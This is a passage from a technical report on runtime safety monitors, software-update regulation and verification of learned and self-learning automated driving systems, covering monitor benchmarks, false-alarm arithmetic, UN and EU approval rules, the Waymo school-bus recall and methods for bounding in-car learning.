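Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, compared four kinds of monitor on Apollo, Baidu's modular driving software, in simulated highway cut-ins and at an intersection without protected turns. Their own monitor is a small network that reads what Apollo's modules produce over ten frames, from detected objects to braking commands, and predicts whether the car will crash within three seconds. They set each monitor to raise false alarms in about 5% or 1% of safe frames. The table shows the share of frames in the last three seconds before a crash that each one flagged:

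| Monitor | Highway, 5% | Highway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
| RSS | 32% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 8% | 53% | 24% |
| New monitor | 47% | 18% | 76% | 54% |
| New monitor, retrained on its errors | 54% | 22% | 78% | 56% |

The retraining took place in simulation before release. Cheng and colleagues call the monitor "self-evolving", but its parameters stay fixed in the car, so it is a learned system rather than a self-learning one.

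Time to collision and RSS did poorly, partly because they used the positions and speeds that Apollo perceived, including its errors. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that the moments before a cut-in can look much the same whether or not a crash follows. The comparison is a little unfair to RSS, because its rules are designed to keep a car out of danger, not to predict which short gaps end in a crash, and Apollo was not following them in these tests.

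A monitor that acts on a single frame would intervene far too often, so the researchers also counted how many crashes it predicted with at least three warnings in a row. At the 1% setting, the new monitor predicted 33% of the highway crashes and 83% of those at the intersection, an average of about two seconds ahead. With a response time of half a second, a car travelling at 25 metres per second could lose about half its speed in those two seconds. That would make many crashes much less severe but would not prevent all of them.

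Results from outside driving simulators are less encouraging. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, found that one monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5% had a rate of 26.5% on new cases. In more than half of the episodes that allowed a comparison, every monitor raised its alarm too late for the robot to recover.

*BATON* (2026) used recordings of real driving to predict when control would pass between the driver and the automation. At one false alarm per hour, the best models caught between 2% and 28% of these events, depending on the type of event. This task differs from predicting crashes because drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to danger. Still, the results show how few events a model may catch at a false-alarm rate that people might tolerate.

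### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous situations are so rare that even a very good monitor is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. In a million situations:

- 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are safe, and it raises a false alarm in 9,999 of them.
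- It raises 10,094 alarms in total, of which 95 are right, or about 1 in 106.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Test results can hide this problem because dangerous situations are far more common in tests than in normal driving. In the intersection tests by Cheng and colleagues, 8.7% of frames came shortly before a crash, and 79% of the new monitor's alarms at the 1% setting were right. These figures imply false alarms in about 1.3% of safe frames. If one frame in 10,000 were dangerous, about 1 in 250 of the same monitor's alarms would be right.

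Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a harmless shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next two as well. The reduction is therefore smaller than it would be if false alarms were independent, in which case a 1% rate per frame would fall to one in a million for three consecutive frames.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the car responds. If the car only saves a recording, 105 needless alarms for each correct one are tolerable, and a company can count alarms across its fleet as an indicator of trouble. Braking hard at every alarm is justified only if one correct stop prevents more harm than 105 needless stops cause.

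Needless braking is dangerous mainly for the traffic behind. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second, and another car follows 25 metres behind at the same speed. The following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the automated car suddenly brakes as hard as both cars can, the driver covers 37.5 metres before braking and then hits it. If the automated car slows at 2 metres per second squared, the driver has ample time to react. A sensible design responds to a doubtful alarm by easing off and increasing the gap ahead, and keeps hard braking for hazards that a second sensor confirms.

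### Reaching a safe stop

When the planner keeps failing the checks or an important part breaks, a driverless vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a safe stop. UN texts of 2026 call it a "mitigated risk condition". An attentive driver can take over in a car that has one, but a driverless taxi has to reach this state by itself, even if the fault has disabled its main computer.

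Stopping in the lane is the quickest option. From 25 metres per second, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in about six seconds and 78 metres. But a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, and driving on to a lay-by one kilometre away at 15 metres per second takes more than a minute. The steering, brakes, electrical power and some view of the road must all keep working during that time despite the original fault. The right choice depends on what has failed. If one camera has failed, the car may be able to reach the lay-by, but with no working view of the road it has to stop almost at once.

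Monitors can also cause fallbacks when nothing is wrong. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts whether a plan will still be workable several steps later. In simulations without deliberate faults, it wrongly rejected 1% of plans when it looked one step ahead and 11% when it looked six steps ahead. With six steps, the vehicle averaged 1.5 fallbacks and completed only two-thirds of its missions. With eight steps, wrong rejections fell to 2%. This erratic pattern may be chance, because the published success rates are consistent with just six runs per setting. The paper recommends four steps as a compromise, because a monitor that looks only one or two steps ahead reacts too late to real problems.

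### What companies put in their cars

Waymo (2026) says that its driverless cars have an independent onboard validation layer, an AI-based system that monitors every path the driving software proposes. The company calls this layer essential for driverless operation on a large scale. It argues that the decisions of a single end-to-end network, which turns pixels into steering commands, are hard to understand. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that competitors' growing reliance on such networks introduces risks because even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but end-to-end systems are difficult to inspect, and Japan has raised the same problem with the UN.

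In Waymo's layer, unlike in the classic Simplex design, the checker is itself a learned system. It can recognise dangers that nobody has written a rule for, but engineers can't verify it as they would verify a formula for braking distance. It needs its own requirements, data and tests.

It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one foundation model, a large network trained for many tasks, that underlies the driving software, the simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving. According to a passage from Waymo's AI blog, quoted by a user on the forum page *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, one part of this model generates both the car's paths and signals for validating them. The layer may also use other information, so it doesn't necessarily have the same blind spots as the planner. But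 if a gap in the shared training data affects both, then by the earlier arithmetic a better checker would help little.

NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to carmakers, combines its DRIVE AV software with a safety architecture called Halos, which includes conventional rule-based functions, such as automatic emergency braking, that can work alongside an end-to-end model. DRIVE AV first appeared in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA describes the system in that car as "Level 2++", meaning advanced assistance with a driver who remains responsible. The main advantage of running a conventional stack in parallel is that fixed rules are unlikely to fail in exactly the same situations as a trained network. However, the rules still depend on perception, which may use the same cameras or a trained detector.

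A second stack also adds its own faults, as when SMIRK's safety cage rejected a real construction worker. Developers have to decide whether the car should brake when only one stack signals a danger. Suppose each stack misses 1% of dangers and brakes needlessly once every 1,000 kilometres, and the two fail independently. If the car brakes whenever either stack signals a danger, it misses only 0.01% of dangers but brakes needlessly twice every 1,000 kilometres. If it brakes only when both do, needless braking almost disappears, but the car misses about 2% of dangers. With three such stacks and a majority vote, the car would miss only about 0.03% of dangers and rarely brake needlessly, but the developer would have to build and maintain three driving systems with different sensors and training data.

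## Approving a version, watching it in service and replacing it

Suppose a company has finished version 8 of the software for a driverless taxi, with a safety case, test results and a runtime monitor. In Europe, an authority has to approve it before the taxis can carry passengers. Someone then has to notice if version 8 drives worse than expected. Within weeks the company will probably want to install version 9, which has the same structure but different weights, and which the authority has not approved.

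### How an approval stays attached to a version

A software update can change a car without any visible sign, so UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to have a software update management system. This is a set of documented procedures for preparing, recording and delivering updates. An authority audits the procedures and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

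Identification numbers link a vehicle's software to its approvals. Under UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer defines an identifier, the RXSWIN, for the software that contributes to the characteristics approved under Regulation No. X. Software relevant to steering approval under Regulation No. 79, for example, has an R79SWIN. The European Commission created an equivalent for driverless vehicles, the R2022/1426SWIN. An inspector can read an RXSWIN from the car, and the manufacturer must keep a register of the exact software versions each RXSWIN covers.

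The manufacturer has to change the number when a software change leads to an extended or new approval, but can keep it after a smaller change. Two taxis with the same number may therefore run networks with different weights, so crash investigators also need the register.

Before sending out an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects an approved system, adds or alters functions, or affects safe driving in some other way. If an approval is affected, the authority can accept that it still covers the car, ask for more tests or require a new approval. For version 8, this would probably work out as follows:

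| Change | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| New music menu for passengers | The company records the update |
| Pedestrian detector retrained for the same roads | The company assesses the effect, and the authority may ask for tests |
| Motorways added to the operational design domain (ODD) | The authority needs new evidence and at least extends the approval |
| New lidar and a network trained for it | The authority extends the approval or treats the car as a new type |

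The retrained detector is the difficult case because neither the size of the update nor the number of altered weights shows how much the behaviour has changed. Retraining can alter millions of weights and hardly affect how the car drives, while a few hundred added images can change how it responds to one group of people. The Commission counts vehicles as one type if they don't differ in essential aspects such as the "system characteristics and design" of the driving system. A retrained network has the same design, but a car that now brakes later for cyclists arguably has different characteristics.

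WP.29, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules, addressed AI updates in a guidance document in June 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), such updates "shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification". Under this guidance, a self-learning car could by itself make only insignificant changes to its approved driving. The guidance isn't binding. Its drafters first called it a resolution but dropped the word because they thought the text wasn't mature enough.

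Updates also continue after a model goes out of production. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a revised version of Regulation No. 156 makes the identification numbers mandatory for updates to cars already registered. Manufacturers may also apply for separate software approvals for registered and new cars. A ten-year-old taxi with worn sensors may need a different network from a new taxi.

### What Regulation No. 185 requires

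Regulation No. 156 covers how manufacturers handle updates, whatever the software does. In June 2026, WP.29 voted for two texts about automated driving itself, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Their main requirements are similar, but Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. The global regulation comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. It has no direct effect on those manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, or explain in writing why it can't.

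Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, by the end of January 2027. A country can accept the regulation but delay applying it. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, which doesn't fit this timetable.

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the lowest level of automation covered as Level 3, where the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the system signals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the expert group's Japanese co-chair told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring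 in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

For version 8, the company would have to satisfy four main requirements:

1. **Safety management.** Auditors examine how the company finds hazards, trains its staff and makes decisions about safety over the whole life of the system.
2. **The safety case.** The company argues that version 8 poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver.
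3. **Tests.** The evidence has to include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and the authority can run tests of its own to confirm the results.
4. **Monitoring in service.** The taxis must record safety-relevant data, and the company must report on their performance after release.

Manufacturers have considerable freedom in how they compare a system with a careful driver. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer can compare its system with a model of a human driver, or define how a good driver should behave and check that the system behaves that way. It has to explain its choice, but the guidance does not rank the approaches. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objected that a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. Two companies could apply different standards and both conclude that their cars are as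 safe as a careful driver.

A flexible rule suits learned systems, which developers can train to pass published tests, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the people who assess the evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain's experts listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 in October 2026 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that match no requirement.

Britain also raised the question of whether an authority could approve a supplier's driving system as a separate unit. Several carmakers could then use it without repeating every assessment, but the supplier might withhold information from them, and it would be unclear who was legally responsible for what. The same problems could arise with version 9, because the supplier might retrain the network while the carmaker is responsible for the finished vehicle.

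Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting in the draft global regulation: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance that the European Commission proposed in May 2026 states that the manufacturer should analyse every occurrence but need not correct every problem it finds. The manufacturer should weigh the consequences of the problem against the impact of making a change. This is reasonable for a learned system, because retraining can introduce new errors, but a manufacturer could also use the same reasoning to excuse leaving a known fault uncorrected.

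The draft global regulation contained a statement on the use of AI. In December 2025, the trade associations of carmakers and suppliers submitted a paper, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, to clarify that statement. The harder questions about trained models have been left for later negotiations.

### The European Union and the United States

The EU has had approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a defined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk throughout the lifetime of the driving system, which the European Commission defines as the period in which the system is available on the vehicle. A version that was acceptable in 2026 could therefore fail the requirement in 2030 if the streets have changed.

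Driverless vehicles often need exemptions from older vehicle rules, and the EU's small-series scheme grants these for at most 1,500 registrations per type a year. In March 2026 the European Commission added technical requirements for valet parking so that it could lift this limit for parking systems, but not for taxis. For valet parking, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the operating manual must describe how the operator will assess planned changes to the area where the cars drive. If a garage plans to add a ramp, for example, the operator has to check that the cars can handle it, even though their software is the same.

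Even when a driver is supervising, end-to-end software may not meet UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance. Two officials of the RDW, the Dutch approval authority, explained why in June 2026. Engineers sometimes can't hold a single large model to specific limits, and its behaviour is hard to repeat exactly in a traditional test (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026, *ADAS L2 developments*).

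Article 39 of the EU's general approval regulation allows exemptions from existing rules for new technologies that conflict with them. To get approval, a manufacturer has to explain the conflict and prove with test results that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that follows the rules. The RDW then checks the company's safety management, safety concept and simulator, and tests the car on a track and on public roads. Gouweleeuw and Mostert compare the road tests to a driving exam. The first approval applies in only one member state. After approval, the manufacturer keeps reporting to the authority, and the effect of each software update on the exemptions has to be assessed.

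In the United States, version 8 would need no federal approval, though some states require permits. The federal standards mostly cover the vehicle's equipment and crash protection, and some assume a human driver. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that companies complained about requirements for manual controls, and that NHTSA published 14 rules in June 2026 to remove obsolete text.

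NHTSA acts mainly after release, by investigating defects and overseeing recalls. Since 2021 it has also required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) reports that NHTSA's analysis includes crashes in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without such a window, the statistics would omit crashes in which the system handed back control one second before impact.

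Consumer Reports wants companies to report mileage as well as crashes, because a crash count is hard to interpret without it. It also wants independent experts to check safety cases if the United States adopts them. Otherwise, it argues, a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation". NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases and on monitoring after deployment, and is taking comments until July 2027. Because the guidance is voluntary, NHTSA can't use it to make a company wait before releasing a new version.

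### Indicators that give warning before a crash

Once version 8 is on the road, crashes are too rare to give early warning of trouble, so companies also track safety performance indicators, which measure how safely a fleet is driving. Lagging indicators count harm that has happened, such as injuries, while leading indicators count events that often come before harm, such as near misses or very short gaps between vehicles.

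A leading indicator is useful only if it is linked to crashes. The European Commission tested several indicators on SHRP2, a large American collection of everyday driving recordings that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres) separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision.

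AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows the share of crashes an indicator catches at each possible rate of false alarms. The area under it equals the chance that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect indicator gives 1.

For example, suppose the gaps before three crashes were 4, 6 and 15 metres, and the gaps in three normal recordings were 10, 20 and 30 metres. Pairing each crash with each normal recording gives nine pairs. The crash has the shorter gap in every pair except that of 15 and 10 metres. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the crash has the shorter gap, which here is 8/9, or 0.89, close to the Commission's result for distance headway.

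An indicator with an AUC of 0.883 would catch only about half the crashes if its threshold were set to raise false alarms in 5% of normal driving. This assumes that the danger scores for crashes and for normal driving follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same conditions, time to collision would catch 39%. It may do worse because it doesn't register the danger of following closely at equal speeds. The comparison also depends on when the indicator is measured, since the gap just before a rear-end collision is short by definition.

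These indicators are therefore too weak to use for deciding when a single car should brake hard, but they can help to compare versions. Suppose version 8 has 200 very short gaps in 100,000 miles and version 9 has 260 over the same distance. If the events are independent, the difference of 60 has a standard error of √(200 + 260), or about 21, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At the rate recorded for Waymo's fleet, 100,000 miles would produce an average of only 0.07 injury crashes, too few to compare the versions.

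The recordings show people driving, though, and a car driven by software may crash in other ways. A person who follows too closely may also be tired or distracted, which adds to the danger. A computer that keeps the same gap has neither problem, but it may fail to recognise an overturned lorry however close it gets. If developers train version 9 to keep longer gaps, the indicator will improve whether or not the car has become safer in other respects. The Commission plans to extend its analysis to more data, including new road recordings.

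### From a recorded failure to a new version

If the records show that version 8 sometimes brakes late for people pushing bicycles, the company begins by collecting similar cases. The cars can't upload everything their cameras record, so the company sets triggers for saving a recording, such as hard braking, an alarm from the runtime monitor or a request for remote help. Engineers can then search the stored data for more people pushing bicycles. The triggers limit what the company can learn, because a car that fails to detect someone and passes her without braking may not save a recording.

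People or other software then label the new cases, and developers retrain the network centrally. The developers mix the new cases with old ones to preserve earlier skills, and set aside some of the new cases for testing.

Regression tests then check that the new version can still do what the old one could. The total score is a poor guide to this, because a higher score can hide new failures. Suppose version 8 passes 9,900 of 10,000 scenarios and version 9 passes 9,930. Version 9 may have passed 70 scenarios that version 8 failed and failed 40 that version 8 passed. Engineers have to look at those 40. The company might accept them if most are minor, such as a slightly jerky stop, but it should not if ten involve children near parked cars.

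The company can also run version 9 in the taxis, disconnected from the steering and brakes, and record where its decisions differ from version 8's. This tests version 9 on real camera images from many streets at little risk. But because version 8 is driving, the test can't show what would have happened after version 9's decisions, which is also the weakness of replaying a recording.

After that, a few cars get the new version first. Suppose version 9 has a new fault that appears once in 100,000 miles on average. With 100 taxis each driving 200 miles a day, the fault has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 15 days, and would appear about three times on average. If the company installed version 9 in all 3,000 taxis at once, the fault would appear about six times a day. The small release helps only if someone recognises the fault when it appears. A fault that occurs once in 10 million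 miles would almost certainly not appear during those 15 days.

If version 9 turns out to be worse, the company can go back to version 8. Regulation No. 156 requires a car to be able to restore its previous software, or reach a safe state, when an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. That rule concerns installation, so it does not cover a version that installs correctly but drives dangerously. Going back to version 8 also brings back the late braking that version 9 was meant to fix. The company could instead limit where or when the taxis drive until version 10 is ready.

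In a self-learning fleet, 3,000 cars might need to return to 3,000 different earlier states. The company could reset them all to the factory version, but they would lose everything useful they had learned.

### Waymo and the school buses

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. In October, NHTSA opened a defect investigation covering about 2,000 cars.

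In a letter to Waymo in November, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 similar cases since the start of the school year in which the company's cars had illegally passed the district's buses. At least five happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away during the hours when children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined.

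In December Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA for 3,067 cars. None had to go to a workshop, because Waymo had already installed new software in all of them by 17 November. For a company that owns its fleet, a recall of this kind is mainly a legal record of a defect and its remedy, and it doesn't prove that the remedy works. The Austin district continued to report violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

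Much of the evidence came from cameras on the buses. Distance headway and time to collision would probably have revealed little, since a car can pass a stopped bus smoothly with plenty of room on every side. Someone outside the company had to notice the error, because nothing triggers hard braking or a saved recording when the software wrongly classifies passing as allowed.

Checking the repair is also harder than the simple rule suggests. A new version that wrongly passes one stopped bus in 100 has a 61% chance of getting through 50 encounters without a mistake. It takes about 300 error-free encounters to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Tests should be counted in encounters rather than miles, because a fleet can drive millions of miles in the summer holidays and meet hardly any school buses. Track tests with a real bus can supply more encounters, but they have to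 vary the road layout, the light, the other traffic and when the stop arm comes out.

NHTSA can investigate whether a recall remedy is adequate, as it did in 2024 after Tesla's recall of its Autopilot system, but by then the new software is already on the road. An authority that had to approve the update could have asked for evidence about school buses first. The delay would also have kept the older software in use for longer, and that software was passing buses too.

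### Should an authority look at every retrained model?

The Netherlands proposed a different arrangement in October 2026, in which manufacturers would have an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the AI management system would cover data, model development and testing, change control and monitoring in operation. The authority would regulate these procedures instead of setting technical requirements for the AI. The proposal is meant to avoid special tests for AI products and the re-approval of model updates.

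There are practical reasons to audit a company's development process instead of approving each version. If a company finishes a version every two weeks and approval takes twelve weeks, its cars always run software that is six versions old, and known faults stay on the road while the fixes await approval. Authorities also have few people who can judge a neural network, and an audit lets them concentrate on whether the company collects the right data, tests for regressions and stops a bad release.

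But good procedures can still produce a bad version. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, had an unusually thorough and open development process, and its safety cage still rejected the construction worker. An auditor might have confirmed that the team reported results by group without seeing that this group did badly. Waymo also had an established release process when it sent out the school-bus update. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 guidance, unless model updates that significantly change approved behaviour still go back to the authority. The RDW's own practice with end-to-end driver assistance is stricter, since it includes assessing how software updates affect the exemptions.

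In the same month, Japan asked whether vehicles with end-to-end systems need requirements of their own. Its concerns about reproducing decisions and finding the cause of a crash would remain even if every manufacturer passed an audit. An audit can establish that a company stores the data needed to replay a failure, but someone still has to replay it and find out why the car failed.

As a compromise, the authority could approve in advance a set of tests, including some that the company never sees, and the largest change in behaviour it will accept. A retrained model that stayed within these limits could be released at once, and any other would need a new review. In the bicycle example, the authority might allow earlier braking but no increase, for any group, in pedestrians the system fails to detect. This would be faster than a full approval and would still produce evidence about each version,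 though only about the behaviour that the tests cover.

A separate UN group on AI is working on common guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), Britain and Germany proposed it in 2025 because manufacturers were presenting vehicles with AI in safety-critical functions and authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how they were developed. The group has until June 2027 to deliver a reference document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). In July 2026 its chairs were still offering to help repair "structural shortcomings" in the draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The document may not settle the dispute either. Sweden has pointed out that authorities need to know how to assess the use of AI in the longer term, and the EU insists that the group's work must not stop countries from seeking binding rules.

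The experts who will amend Regulation No. 185 are due to first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda includes approvals, safety cases and monitoring in service. Even the Dutch proposal, the most permissive under discussion, includes change control, which depends on a company examining each new model before its cars use it. A car that trained itself on the road would need its changes checked some other way.

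## Ways to verify a vehicle that learns while it drives

An authority that approves one frozen model at a time can't keep up with a fleet in which each car's model changes every day. Engineers have therefore looked for something more stable to verify than the current weights, such as the limits within which a car may learn, the procedure that checks each change, or a safety monitor that doesn't learn.

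### Limits tested before sale

Engineers could limit a self-learning car the way they limit an adaptive gearbox, by letting it adjust only a few values and checking the full range of those values before sale. This would suit a function that learns the owner's preferred following distance.

Suppose the car may change only its time headway *h*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by its own speed. If both vehicles travel at speed *v* and the leader suddenly brakes to a stop, the car avoids a collision if

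*h* ≥ ρ + (*v*/2)(1/*b* − 1/*B*)

Here ρ is the car's response time, *b* its own braking and *B* the leader's. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, and braking of 6 and 8 metres per second squared on a dry road or 4 and 6 on a wet one, the minimum headways are:

| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.79 s | 1.08 s |
| 90 km/h | 1.02 s | 1.54 s |
| 130 km/h | 1.25 s | 2.00 s |

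A car could be allowed to learn any headway from 1.3 to 2.5 seconds, all of which are long enough on a dry road at up to 130 km/h. Engineers only have to check the 1.3-second minimum, because a longer gap can only help when the vehicle ahead brakes. Whatever the car experiences, even a year with an owner who tailgates, it can't learn a headway below that minimum. On a wet road, 1.3 seconds is too short at 90 km/h, so the minimum has to rise with speed and in bad weather. This check also assumes that the car detects the vehicle ahead and that its brakes work as designed, so learning must not affect detection or braking.

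With steps of 0.1 seconds, there are 13 possible headways, few enough to test in other situations too, such as cut-ins. Ten settings with 13 values each have 138 billion combinations, too many to test. In *Towards Practical Runtime Verification and Validation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, Tamura, Villegas and colleagues (2013) make the same distinction for adaptive software in general. Developers can verify a system before release if it switches between a few possible results, but not if there are very many.

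A neural network far exceeds that limit. Even if each weight in ALVINN's small network could take only two values, the number of possible versions would have more than 1,000 digits. There is also no direction in which changing a weight is always safer. Raising one might lengthen the gap the vehicle keeps behind lorries but shorten it behind motorcycles.

Interval bounds, which can prove claims about a frozen network, can also cover small changes to its weights. The two-unit braking network used earlier to explain them shows how quickly the bounds become too loose. With fixed weights, the calculation proved that the output was at least 0.2 for every input in the chosen range, and the car brakes whenever the output is above 0. Suppose each of the six weights may now change by up to 5%:

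1. The first hidden unit is at least 0.95 × 0.6 − 1.05 × 0.3 = 0.255.
2. The second is at most 1.05 × 0.8 + 1.05 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.155.
3. The output is at least 0.95 × 0.255 − 1.05 × 0.155, or about 0.08.

The car therefore still brakes, whatever it learns within those limits. If the weights may change by 10%, the same steps give a minimum of −0.04, which is too low to prove that the car brakes, although the true minimum is 0.12. Better algorithms would bring the calculated minimum closer to the true one. But in a network with 50 layers, a 5% increase in every layer could multiply a signal by about 11, so limits tight enough for a proof may prevent the car from learning anything useful.

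### Self-learning functions already on sale

Adaptive gearboxes are the oldest common example of a system that learns while the car is driven, and they affect how a car accelerates but not where it steers or when it brakes. Some newer functions come closer to safety-critical control. In October 2019, Hyundai announced a cruise control that learns how much distance to keep, how briskly to accelerate and how quickly to respond to traffic from its owner's driving. It reached the market in 2020 in the GV80, from Hyundai's luxury brand Genesis. Hyundai said it had programmed the function not to learn unsafe driving patterns.

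This is nearly the same as the headway example, and it shows that carmakers have let some learning affect braking. However, the driver supervises the cruise control and remains responsible. To judge the function, an assessor would need to know the shortest gap it can learn at each speed and whether that gap grows in the rain.

Some steering software also learns while the car drives. The American company comma.ai sells a device that adds driver assistance to existing cars and runs open-source software called openpilot. Openpilot estimates the car's steering ratio, which is how far the steering wheel turns for each degree the road wheels turn, and uses the estimate to steer. The published code treats an estimate as invalid if it is below half or above twice the expected value. The driver supervises here too, and the neural network that plans the path does not learn in the car.

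These products adjust a few numbers that engineers can name and limit. No company is known to sell a driverless car that retrains its own detector or planner on the road.

### Checking each change inside the car

If limits on the weights are impractical, a car could examine every change before adopting it. Tamura and colleagues describe adaptation as a loop of observing, analysing, planning and executing, and add a verification step between planning and executing. In a car, the loop might work like this:

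1. The car records that it often brakes late for cyclists at dusk.
2. It analyses the recordings and concludes that its detector needs to change.
3. It trains a candidate detector without connecting it to the brakes.
4. A verifier tests the candidate against the safety requirements.
5. The car installs the candidate if it passes, and otherwise keeps the old detector.

The verifier checks whether the changed system would stay in its "viability zone", the set of states in which it meets its requirements. Tamura and colleagues want safety-critical systems to run this check before a change takes effect. Their example is an online shop that adds computing capacity for busy days such as Black Friday. The shop can check the structure of its new software in advance, but it can measure the speed only after the change. A few minutes of slow checkout is tolerable, but a car's new detector has to be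 checked before the car relies on it in traffic.

The guarantee is therefore limited by the tests a car can run while parked. If the car stores 10,000 ten-second scenes at ten images per second, a computer that processes 100 images per second could replay them all in under three hours. If the candidate network passes every scene, and the scenes are a fair sample, its failure rate per scene is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This test is useful for catching a badly damaged network, but a car meets far more than 10,000 scenes a year, and replayed scenes don't respond to the car's actions.

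Small errors in the verifier add up across a fleet. If 10,000 cars each propose one change a night, 1% of the changes are harmful, and the verifier catches 99% of those, then on average one harmful change gets through every night. The stored scenes also become less informative with use, because a car that keeps trying candidate changes until one passes will eventually find some that work better in those scenes than on the road.

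Formal proof would give stronger evidence, but Tamura and colleagues point out that such methods often take too much computation to run regularly during use. Repeating even the greyscale-camera proof described earlier would take about 43 days on a single processor of the kind originally used. Small planners are more promising. With the best tools from the 2026 verification competition, a computer as fast as the organisers' could complete all the standard checks on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in about six hours at most. A car might therefore be able to verify a small change to its planner overnight, but not a change to its perception system.

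Checks made while a car is in use can draw on facts that its developers could only guess before sale. Tamura and colleagues argue that this can greatly reduce the number of cases to verify. A car could approve a change only for tomorrow's route, load and forecast weather, and let the approval expire afterwards. They also suggest verifying the states most likely to come next. A car with a headway of 1.8 seconds could check headways of 1.7 and 1.9 seconds beforehand, then switch quickly if necessary.

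The learning loop needs verification as well. In *ActivFORMS* (2019), a method for building self-adaptive software, developers produce evidence before release that the loop itself behaves correctly, and the running system continually produces evidence that the options it chooses serve its goals. This division of work suits cars because an authority could approve the loop once. But the method starts from models of the system and its goals, and nobody has an adequate model of a goal such as detecting every cyclist.

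Requirements may change too, for example when a car crosses a border and the traffic rules are different. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023) adds a second, higher loop that adapts the checks to the new requirements. It builds the new checks from templates with precisely defined meanings, which restricts how the checks can change as the system changes. Without such a restriction, a car that could rewrite its own checks might loosen them enough for a dangerous change to pass.

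Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that fixed interfaces between modules allow a car to verify only the part that has changed, provided each module meets its specification. They also find that this approach reaches its limits as modules increasingly influence each other. If the planner directs where the detector looks and the detector's results then alter the plan, a change that looks harmless in one can cause bad behaviour in both. In an end-to-end system, a change to any weight may affect the whole drive.

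### Learning under a fixed guard

A third option is to let the driving software learn freely and have a conventional system restrict what it may do. Runtime monitors for frozen models work the same way, but here the monitor has to remain valid for software that nobody has tested. Ullrich and colleagues hold that AI in highly automated vehicles must either never make an error or have a monitor that can intervene, and nobody can guarantee that a network that is still learning will never make an error.

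Control engineers often build such a guard with a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the system is safe. For a car following another, it could be the margin

*s* = *d* − *Tv*

where *d* is the gap, *v* the car's speed and *T* the required headway. The guard permits only accelerations that satisfy

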